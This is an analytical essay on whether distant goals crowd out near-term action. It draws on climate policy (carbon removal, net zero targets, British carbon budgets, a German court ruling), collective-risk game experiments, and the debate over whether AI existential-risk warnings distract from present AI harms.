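People can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it, so Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, studied behaviour. They placed Facebook adverts for a large American environmental group and reached about 340,000 users in three experiments, two of which covered carbon removal. Some users saw a message about cutting emissions. Others saw one that described removal either as a distraction from cuts or as a way to make them unnecessary. In one experiment, they counted how many people then signed up for the group's newsletter.

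| Message | Liberals who signed up | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Don't let removal distract from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal avoids the need for cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

Merk and Wagner's main conclusion, that talking about these technologies made little difference, understates the effect on newsletter sign-ups, which fell by more than a third among liberals and by more than half among moderates. The fall among conservatives could be chance. The results for "likes" were mixed.

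The fall in sign-ups does not clearly show mitigation deterrence, though. The message that warned against removal lowered sign-ups about as much as the one that promoted it. Messages about solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by blocking some sunlight) also lowered sign-ups among liberals and moderates. Perhaps people just lost interest in a longer advert about something unfamiliar.

Sloot and Bostrom call the evidence from earlier studies mixed. In their own experiment on 2,891 Americans, some people read that direct air capture was essential, and others that the need for it depended on future emissions cuts. The wording had only a weak effect on support. People who worried more about climate change supported the technology more, but they were also more likely to expect it to prolong the use of fossil fuels.

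People who have a day to think about carbon removal don't seem to treat it as a reason to cut emissions less either. CSPO's *Climate Conundrum Report Interim* (2026) describes two citizen forums, in Boston and Vancouver, where 113 participants focused on adaptation and emission cuts and saw removal mainly as a supplement.

So voters are probably not the main channel for mitigation deterrence. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Perceptions and communication* that most of them know little about removal. McLaren and Markusson's history concerns modellers, ministers and energy companies, and surveys of the public cannot rule out deterrence among them. Merk and Wagner cite one earlier survey in which climate engineering weakened laypeople's commitment to emissions cuts but not experts'. That is mildly reassuring, although experts' survey answers may not match how they would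 make real decisions, such as whether to build a power station.

### The case for a zero target

Geden defended a zero target on the grounds that everyone can work out from it what they have to do. Under a 2 °C limit, for example, the managers of a cement company can say that their emissions fit within the limit, and nobody can prove them wrong. If the national goal is an 80 per cent cut, they can hope that their emissions will be among the 20 per cent that remain. If the goal is zero, they need a way to make cement without emissions, and they may need it soon, since a kiln built today could still be running in 2050.

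The word "net" makes the target somewhat ambiguous again, because the managers can hope that someone else will remove what they emit. Armstrong and McLaren contrast a world that cuts emissions to a very low level and removes the small remainder with one that keeps emitting a lot and removes a lot. Both worlds are at net zero, but for BECCS to make a major contribution, countries might have to convert between a quarter and four fifths of the land they now farm, which would push up food prices for the world's poor. Geden's argument is therefore strongest where a government limits how much removal may count toward the target, for example by setting separate targets for cuts and for removal.

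Defenders can also point out that a target has to come before the work. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues remark in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* that promising only what was already certain to happen would not be ambitious. On this view, a target should be judged by whether plans and policies follow.

Net Zero Tracker finds that 73 per cent of national net zero targets are now in law or formal policy, up from 67 per cent a year earlier. Among companies with a target, 78 per cent have a plan for reaching it, up from 69 per cent, but only 11 per cent meet all seven of the tracker's minimum standards.

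The tracker also covers the 50 largest listed companies, more of which were weakening or dropping their emission targets than strengthening them. Most of these changes date from 2024 or later, and oil, gas and financial companies made many of them. If a company weakens its milestones but keeps its net zero date, the distant goal at least helps the company appear committed, though it might have abandoned the milestones even without that goal.

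### Rating the promises

In ratings published in 2023, Rogelj and colleagues assessed each national net zero target on whether it was legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for it, and whether existing policies would bring emissions down by 2030. The European Union met all three criteria, so its target was rated "higher confidence". About 90 per cent of the targets they assessed were rated "lower" or "much lower" confidence.

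The researchers then estimated how much the world would warm if governments kept only some of their promises. Under current policies alone, the central estimate for 2100 was 2.6 °C. Meeting the higher-confidence targets as well lowered it to 2.4 °C, adding the lower-confidence targets lowered it to 2.0 °C, and adding the rest lowered it to 1.9 °C. If governments also kept all their promises for 2030, warming would peak at 1.7 °C. Most of the projected reduction in warming thus depended on promises that the researchers did not find convincing.

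UNEP has since published similar estimates. The 2025 figures below come from Imperial College London's *Pledges and policies*, and the 2026 figures come from the Mail & Guardian.

| What governments do | Rogelj and colleagues, 2023 | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.6 °C | 2.8 °C | 2.8 °C |
| Also meet their credible net zero targets | 2.4 °C | 2.5 °C | – |
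| Keep every promise | 1.7 °C | 1.9 °C | 2.1 °C |

The first two columns are not quite comparable. Rogelj and colleagues give the middle of the range, whereas UNEP's 2025 figures give warming a 66 per cent chance of staying below the stated level. On that more cautious basis, the 2023 figure of 2.4 °C becomes 2.6 °C, so the 2025 figure of 2.5 °C is a very slight improvement. UNEP's 2025 figure also assumes that countries meet their unconditional nearer-term pledges, and its test of credibility does not consider legal force.

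The outlook got worse in 2026 because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and because researchers revised past emissions upwards, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

Governments have also been late with their nearer promises. Under the Paris Agreement they must submit a new national plan every five years, and the plans for 2035 were due in February 2025. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025) reports that only 60 parties, with 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced a plan by the end of that September. By November, 72 parties had submitted one, and by October 2026 around two thirds of all countries had.

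Governments' new plans fall well short of the cuts needed to keep the overshoot of 1.5 °C as small as possible. Compared with 2025, global emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If governments carried out their plans in full, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year, or 6 billion for staying below 2 °C. Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes.

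The longer governments wait, the faster they must cut emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the necessary annual cuts at around 4 per cent until 2030, 7 per cent in the early 2030s, and 9 per cent from 2035 to 2050. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, explained the situation by saying "We procrastinated," according to The Free Press Journal's *UN Sounds Climate Alarm, Calls For 18% Cut In Global Carbon Emissions* (2026).

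It is harder to say whether net zero targets encouraged the procrastination. The warming that Climate Action Tracker expects from current policies has hardly changed since 2021, and most countries with a net zero target adopted it before then. Critics could see this as crowding out, but the same years included a pandemic, a war that upset energy markets, and two reversals of American climate policy. Over a longer period, emissions growth has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. That slowdown began before most governments had heard of net zero, so defenders of the targets can't credit them with much of it either.

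### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 limits emissions in the years before 2050 as well as setting a target for 2050 itself. The government must set a limit on total emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years in advance. Because each of these *carbon budgets* covers every year in its period, a government that lets emissions run high early on has to make deeper cuts within the same five years. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year.

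Parliament originally aimed for an 80 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2050, and raised this to net zero in June 2019. Carbon budgets already existed, so the change is a small natural experiment. The budget set in 2016, under the old target, implied a cut of about 57 per cent by 2030. In December 2020 the government promised 68 per cent by 2030, and the next year it set a budget that implied 78 per cent by 2035. Interim commitments became more demanding after the distant goal did, which is the opposite of crowding out. But Britain was about to host the Glasgow summit, which gave it another reason to want to look ambitious.

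Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. The budgets account for some of the fall, but the 2008 recession and the pandemic also lowered emissions, and power companies closed coal plants partly because of a carbon tax and European pollution rules.

In September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, rolled back several near-term policies. He postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, relaxed the plan to phase out gas boilers, and dropped new energy-efficiency rules for landlords. Sustainability by Numbers notes that he denied that any of this endangered the 2050 target.

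This is about as close as climate policy comes to an open case of a distant goal making it easier to drop interim commitments. A leader who claims to still be on course for 2050 can't be proved wrong for decades. But Sunak also used the carbon budgets as an excuse, arguing that Britain had beaten its earlier ones and could therefore go more slowly.

The rollback did less damage than it might have. The government kept a rule requiring 80 per cent of the new cars that manufacturers sell in 2030 to produce no exhaust emissions, so most of the switch to electric cars would still happen on the old schedule. The later carbon budgets also remained law, and ministers still had to show how they would meet them.

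Campaigners had already used that duty in court. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful, because the minister who approved it did not have enough information about whether its policies would meet the budget for the mid-2030s. The government wrote a new plan, which the court rejected in May 2024 because the minister had assumed that every policy would work in full, without properly accounting for the risks. It is hard to imagine a similar case about a promise for 2050 alone, since a government could always say it would add the missing policies later.

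The Labour government that took office in July 2024 restored 2030 as the end date for sales of new cars that run only on petrol or diesel. It also promised to cut emissions by 81 per cent by 2035. According to Imperial College London's summary of the Climate Change Committee's 2025 assessment, Britain had credible plans for 38 per cent of the cuts needed to meet its 2030 pledge and insufficient plans for 14 per cent. The rest carried some risk. The government published a more detailed plan in October 2025, after the assessment.

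The same month, the Conservatives, who had raised the target to net zero in 2019, said they would repeal the Climate Change Act if they returned to power. The carbon budgets have made it embarrassing, and sometimes unlawful, for a British government to delay action, but a majority in Parliament can still abolish them.

### The German Constitutional Court

Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly limits for each sector of the economy. It named greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 as the long-term goal but set no limits for the years after 2030, requiring only that the government set them in 2025.

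A group of mostly young people challenged Germany's climate law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which published its decision in April 2021. The judges used an estimate from the government's environmental advisers that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards as its share of a worldwide effort to keep warming below 1.75 °C. The cuts planned for the 2020s were so modest that Germany would use up most of this by 2030. Since the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, a later government would then have to impose drastic cuts very quickly. Almost everything people do still involves some emissions, so the judges concluded that the law threatened the future freedom of people who were young in 2021.

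The court ordered parliament to set out, by the end of 2022, the path for emissions after 2030. It left the 55 per cent target in place and did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change.

Politicians went further and faster than the court required. The cabinet approved a new version of the law within two weeks, and parliament passed it in June. The new law raised the emissions cut for 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent, added yearly targets for the 2030s that reach 88 per cent in 2040, and moved the neutrality target from 2050 to 2045. Some of this would have happened without the ruling. The European Union had just raised its 2030 target, so Germany would have had to do more, and the Greens were doing well in the polls before that September's election. But the timing strongly suggests that the ruling played a part.

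Under the 2019 law, a ministry had to produce an emergency programme whenever its sector exceeded its yearly emissions limit. Transport repeatedly exceeded its limit, and in 2023 a court in Berlin ordered the government to adopt proper programmes for transport and buildings. In April 2024 the transport minister, Volker Wissing, warned that obeying the law might mean banning driving at weekends.

The coalition changed the law instead. Since July 2024 the government has had to act only if official projections show, two years in a row, that the country as a whole will exceed its permitted emissions total for the years to 2030. This is defensible because a tonne from a power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car and may be cheaper to cut. German emissions were about 48 per cent below 1990 levels in 2024, mostly because of less coal use and, recently, weaker industry. The amendment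 kept the targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045, but the transport ministry no longer has to produce a plan every time its sector misses a yearly limit.

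## Laboratory experiments with early and late targets

Britain and Germany changed their climate targets amid recessions, elections and court cases, so nobody can say how either government would have behaved under different deadlines. Researchers can get closer to an answer in a laboratory by giving some groups a late target and other groups the same late target plus an early one. The players are mostly students and the sums are small, but the groups' rules differ only in the early target, whereas two countries always differ in other ways too.

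### The collective-risk game

Most of this work uses the *collective-risk game*, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others gave. If the fund holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep whatever they have not paid in. If it holds less, they lose all their remaining money with a set probability. They never get their contributions back.

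Each player benefits if the group reaches the target, but benefits most if the others pay for it. If everyone pays €2 a round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. A player who pays nothing while the other five cover the gap keeps €40. If nobody pays and the risk of loss is 90 per cent, each player keeps only €4 on average.

Most of the original groups failed to reach €120. Even at a 90 per cent risk, only about half succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game.

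Groups do better when players can say what they intend to give. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, let some groups announce non-binding pledges twice during a game with a 50 per cent risk. Seven of ten groups with pledges succeeded, compared with five of ten without. Among groups with richer and poorer players, pledges raised the number that succeeded from two to six. Players mostly kept their word. Early payments also mattered. In the first round in which players could choose freely, members of successful groups gave €1.92 on average, while members of failing groups gave €1.25.

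### A target halfway through

In 2011 Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke added an intermediate target to the game, in an experiment described in the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* (2011). They also gave rich players €40 to spend and another €60 that they could lose but not spend, while poor players got €20 and €30 on the same terms. Each of the 57 groups had six rich players, six poor players or three of each. Each group had to collect €120 by round ten, or its members faced a 90 per cent risk of losing the money they could not spend.

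About half the groups also had to collect €60 by the end of round five. If they missed that target, they faced a 20 per cent chance in each later round of losing a tenth of their money.

| Group | Reached €120 with no early target | Reached the early target of €60 | Reached €120 with an early target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | All | All | All |
| Three rich, three poor | About 60% | Nearly all | Two thirds |
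| Six poor players | None | Six of nine | Three of nine |

The early target affected when people paid. Poor groups with the target gave more in the first five rounds than poor groups without it, and the target made mixed groups much more likely to have €60 by halfway. Rich groups reached €120 with or without it.

The effect on the final result was much weaker. There were twelve mixed groups in each version, so the rise from about 60 per cent to two thirds amounts to one group. The three successes among the poor groups could easily be chance. Those groups had exactly €120 to spend, so they could reach the target only by giving up all of it. After round five, payments fell in every type of group, and in the poor groups they stayed low. Mixed groups that failed came closer to the target, with €113 on average instead of €97. Coming closer would have some value in climate policy, but in the game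 a near miss carried the same risk as a complete failure.

Rich players paid for most of the improvement in the mixed groups. With an early target, they gave more when their poor partners gave less, and they gave more than rich players did in all-rich groups. Without an early target, they did not make up for their poor partners' lower contributions. This pattern may not be general, since *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a later experiment with unequal players, found that the poor contributed disproportionately.

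The experiment also introduced the early target and an early penalty together, so players may have responded to the threat of losing money soon. A milestone with no penalty might have had much less effect.

### Four targets and the same result

Milinski and Innocenti (2025), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, ran a larger test with 540 students in 90 groups. Each player had £40, and each group had to collect £120 over ten rounds. A third of the groups had only that target. The others also had to have £24, £48, £72 and £96 in the fund after rounds two, four, six and eight. In one version every missed target cost each player £1, while in the other the penalty rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16.

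Groups with only the final target gave less in early rounds and more in later ones. Until round eight, they gave less than the £12 a round that an even pace required. Groups with intermediate targets gave more just before a check and less straight after it. Only nine of the 30 intermediate-target groups with small penalties, and 12 of the 30 with rising penalties, met all four targets.

About the same proportion of groups reached £120 in all three versions. This agrees with the 2011 experiment better than the earlier talk of a winning formula would suggest, since early targets in both experiments led groups to pay earlier without clearly improving the final result. Rising penalties could even get in the way, as four groups lost so much money for missing early targets that they missed the final one too.

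Milinski and Innocenti blame free riders, whom they define as players who gave less than £20 in total. In this and earlier experiments, around 40 per cent of participants were free riders, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026). Penalties did not change how much free riders gave. Other players usually covered the shortfall, but could not when a group had four or five free riders.

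That explanation is partly circular, because a group in which many people paid too little will tend to fall short by definition. Better evidence is that players' first-round contributions predicted their total contributions fairly well, so many free riders had apparently settled on their approach before they saw any penalty.

How a group sets its early targets may also matter. Milinski and Innocenti cite work by Gallier and colleagues in which players cooperated more when they made frequent voluntary commitments. But when a rule meant to strengthen later action required contributions to keep rising, players started low to avoid larger obligations later.

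### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, the players knew exactly how much they had to collect. Governments do not know exactly how much warming would set off a catastrophe, and AI companies have a similar difficulty with dangerous capabilities. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how such uncertainty affects cooperation, using 400 students in groups of ten.

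Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. In some groups the threshold was instead a random number between 100 and 200, which a computerised wheel picked at the end. In others the size of the loss was uncertain. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

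| What was uncertain | Proposed total | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that did not know the threshold made higher proposals and pledges than the others but contributed about half as much. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged, while around four fifths gave less than their pledge when it was uncertain. In a questionnaire, players said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

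The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 135 chips, the last player can save €15 by giving 15 chips, which cost €6. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the first 100 lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, a player who buys an expensive chip gets back €0.20 of the €1 it costs. The whole group gets €2, so everyone would benefit if all the players bought these chips, but no player gains by buying one alone.

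By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip would pay for itself if the uncertain range were less than about 16 chips wide. A little uncertainty should therefore do little harm to cooperation, which should break down once the range passes a certain width. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a prediction of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line.

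An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. Purely selfish players would have given nothing in the 2012 game, but the groups gave nearly 80 chips. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* likewise summarises the later experiments as showing that people cooperate less than they would with a known threshold but more than they would with none. This gives the mobilising claim some support, although a danger that destroys the players' money is a stronger motive than a goal a government has merely announced.

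### Pledge and review

Under the Paris Agreement, governments share a goal, choose their own pledges and then review one another's progress. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) built a game with the same steps for 195 students in groups of five. Each group had 100 chips. If a group contributed 50 or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20, and the risk fell steadily to zero as contributions rose to 100. The players first set a group target, then made individual pledges, then contributed in two stages.

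In some groups the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). They did this after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end.

With or without grades, targets were higher than pledges, and pledges were higher than contributions. Across all 39 groups, the average target was about 91 chips and the average total pledge was about 85. Groups that had chosen the maximum target of 100 contributed 70 on average, while the rest contributed 59. The higher target may have encouraged people to give more, but groups with more cooperative members could also have been more willing to choose it.

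Review affected what players promised more than what they did. Without it, players proposed a group total of 79 chips on average. Grading after the pledges or at the end raised that by about 13 chips. Contributions rose most, by 19 per cent, when grading came at the end. This cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent, but even that increase in contributions could be due to chance.

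The grades bear on the idea that governments get credit for distant promises. Players graded straight after the pledges got better marks for pledging more. Once others could see the first contributions, pledges no longer affected the marks. At the end, players who had pledged a lot got worse marks than players who had contributed the same amount after pledging less. Players in groups that graded pledges contributed no less than players in groups without grades, so the early credit did not crowd out action.

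Other experiments on pledge and review have had conflicting results. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that neither pledge and review nor starting with easier tasks raised cooperation. But in a laboratory test of the economist Bård Harstad's bargaining model, pledge and review made groups more efficient in every setting.

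### Near and distant goals in one person

Every group in the two-target games had the final target, so these games cannot show whether a distant goal reduces early effort compared with no goal. An older experiment on children allows that comparison, at least for one person working alone.

Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, recruited 40 children aged seven to ten who were very poor at subtraction and disliked it. Three groups took a course of seven half-hour sessions, working through 42 pages of problems on their own. The experimenter suggested that one group aim for six pages a session and that another aim to finish all 42 by the end, which came to the same amount of work. The experimenter told the third group only to do as many pages as they could. A fourth group did not take the course.

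When Bandura and Schunk tested the children after four sessions, those with the near goal had made rapid progress, felt more capable and had become interested in arithmetic. The distant goal had no demonstrable effect. The researchers had expected this, because a distant goal gives people few signs of progress and makes it easy to put off work.

The experiment therefore found no sign that the distant goal motivated the children or held them back. With about ten children in each group, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The experimenter also reminded children of the near goal at the second session, which may have made that goal slightly more effective. Subtraction was the only work in the sessions, so the distant goal had no other task to displace.

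Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) studied displacement directly in *Forgetting all else*. In six studies, when people were committed to a goal and had it in mind, other goals came to mind less easily, an effect the psychologists call *goal shielding*. Shielding was stronger when the other goal served the same broader purpose, and weaker when the other goal helped to achieve the main one. Shielding also helped people pursue the main goal.

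If policy communities behave similarly, goal shielding is another reason to expect a distant goal to displace sea walls more easily than warhead cuts. The evidence is thin, though, because a goal can come to mind less easily without losing its budget. The method also calls for caution. More than a dozen projects have tested priming, a related technique in which a cue brings an idea to mind, in several laboratories at once, and almost none found the expected effect. Goal shielding could also have the opposite effect, making a team absorbed in this year's milestone lose sight of the distant goal.

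### Whether students can stand in for governments

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies, 92 of which used only students. Just 21 included people with a direct interest, such as climate policymakers or workers in affected industries. In most games, players start with no history and cannot talk to one another. They cooperate by handing over money, whereas much climate action means giving up something profitable or convenient. Two of the studies suggest that people's generosity in a game poorly predicts whether they will pay for real carbon credits.

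Martin and colleagues think that games with a threshold fit treaty negotiations best. That seems right for the incentives, which would be much the same for diplomats as for student participants. If uncertainty about the threshold means that each player can expect to lose by contributing, larger sums and better advice will not change that. The success rates are much less likely to apply to treaty negotiations, because governments can use trade sanctions, side payments and long-standing relationships.

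Governments also answer to voters. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, players elected representatives to contribute for them and preferred candidates who gave or promised less than a fair share. Groups of six representatives contributed less, relative to the target, than groups of six people playing for themselves, but they tended to reach the target more often than groups of 18 people deciding individually, at least in later games.

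The games fit agencies and companies less well. A health agency answers to a ministry that sets its budget, whereas each player shares a fund with five equals. Companies are more like the players, since each might prefer its rivals to bear the cost of caution. But a company that holds back a product may lose customers to those rivals, and the collective-risk game has no equivalent to this loss.

None of these games reproduces a wait of decades. The last round comes soon after the first, the players cannot move the deadline, and a student who pays too little in round three still has to play round ten. Ministers often leave office before the deadline arrives, so the games probably understate how much governments delay.

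## Existential risk and present harms

People who work on AI policy disagree about which danger should come first, unlike the players in a collective-risk game, who all face the same one. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that talk of extinction, or *existential risk*, was drawing attention and money away from harm that AI was already doing through biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation. They argued that the community's focus on a far-off catastrophe was holding back rules and research for the present.

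### Who made the charge and who answered it

*Nature* made the charge in an editorial that June. *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also did not want speculation to crowd out "proximate challenges". Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

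The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, repeated the original complaint. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, objected more to the money such warnings attract than to the attention they divert. Marcus thinks a decade of them has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is world-changing and invest billions more.

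Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk, so they are not neutral. They break the charge into four claims: that talk of extinction brings in hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

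Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that growth better, and also explains the rise in fear. They point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, but they allow for some trade-offs, since a rule that makes companies remove bias from their training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

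### What alarming headlines did to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether these narratives draw attention away from present harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

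One group in each experiment read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked separately about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

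The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings of immediate harms. A minus sign means concern fell, as the distraction charge predicts.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
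| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look true by luck. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result a critic could use, just missed the usual cut-off and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

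The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in the third experiment still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the two about equal in impact. Concern about the present therefore did not fall when concern about the future rose, much as worry about climate change had persisted after COVID-19 arrived. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was slightly more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

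Five headlines are a small dose, though, and a critic could say that years of coverage work differently.

### What moves people to act

Worry does not always lead to action. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This made them choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every message important.

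Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act. They now recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children, because public demand for action on these will also make it easier to pass laws against catastrophic risks. If they are right, concern about present harms can build support for action on the distant risk. The results are evidence against the idea that a distant danger mobilises the general public, although warnings of extinction evidently did motivate the specialists. The test measured only which messages people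 preferred. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

This is weak evidence about policy communities, because a survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten without having to choose between them. But a foundation with $10 million cannot give all of it to both causes, a regulator with five AI specialists has to decide what they will work on this year, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. Because their attention is limited, people in these positions could neglect bias even while the public worried about it as much as ever.

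Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument and has since said he was mistaken, also distinguishes between individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the argument has failed for both. Since President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the camps working on extinction risk and on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, despite being unwilling to work together.

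### Money, laws and institutes

The executive order addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, even though officials drafted it in the months when extinction was in the news and crowding out might be expected. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held the next month provides more support for the claim of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that governments could handle those issues at home or through existing international bodies.

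Swoboda and colleagues also cite web searches and grants. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the spring of 2023. In a simple statistical model that accounts for general interest in AI, searches about extinction had little effect on searches for most critics and present harms. They seemed to reduce interest in copyright and increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, by similar amounts. The model leaves out many other things that could affect both kinds of searches.

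Grants are closer to what the critics had in mind. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly rate from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they did not say over how many years.

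These figures rule out a collapse in funding, at least in the first months. The warnings could still have crowded out some funding, because ChatGPT had made every kind of work on AI easier to fund. If a group's income doubled when it would otherwise have tripled, the critics would still be right. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so they may have approved some of the money before the warnings became prominent.

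Newer evidence from state legislatures mostly goes against the charge. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. In 2026 the busiest subject was companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user and have caused alarm over their effect on children. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Two Democratic-controlled states passed such laws in 2025, and six Democratic and eight Republican states passed these or similar laws in 2026. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes a wider shift from general AI laws to bills on particular harms, for instance in health care and employment.

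Legislators also worked on rules for the most advanced models. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that builds on transparency rules in California and New York and would require outside audits from 2028. Three years after the statement on extinction, states were acting on both kinds of risk, but doing more about present harms.

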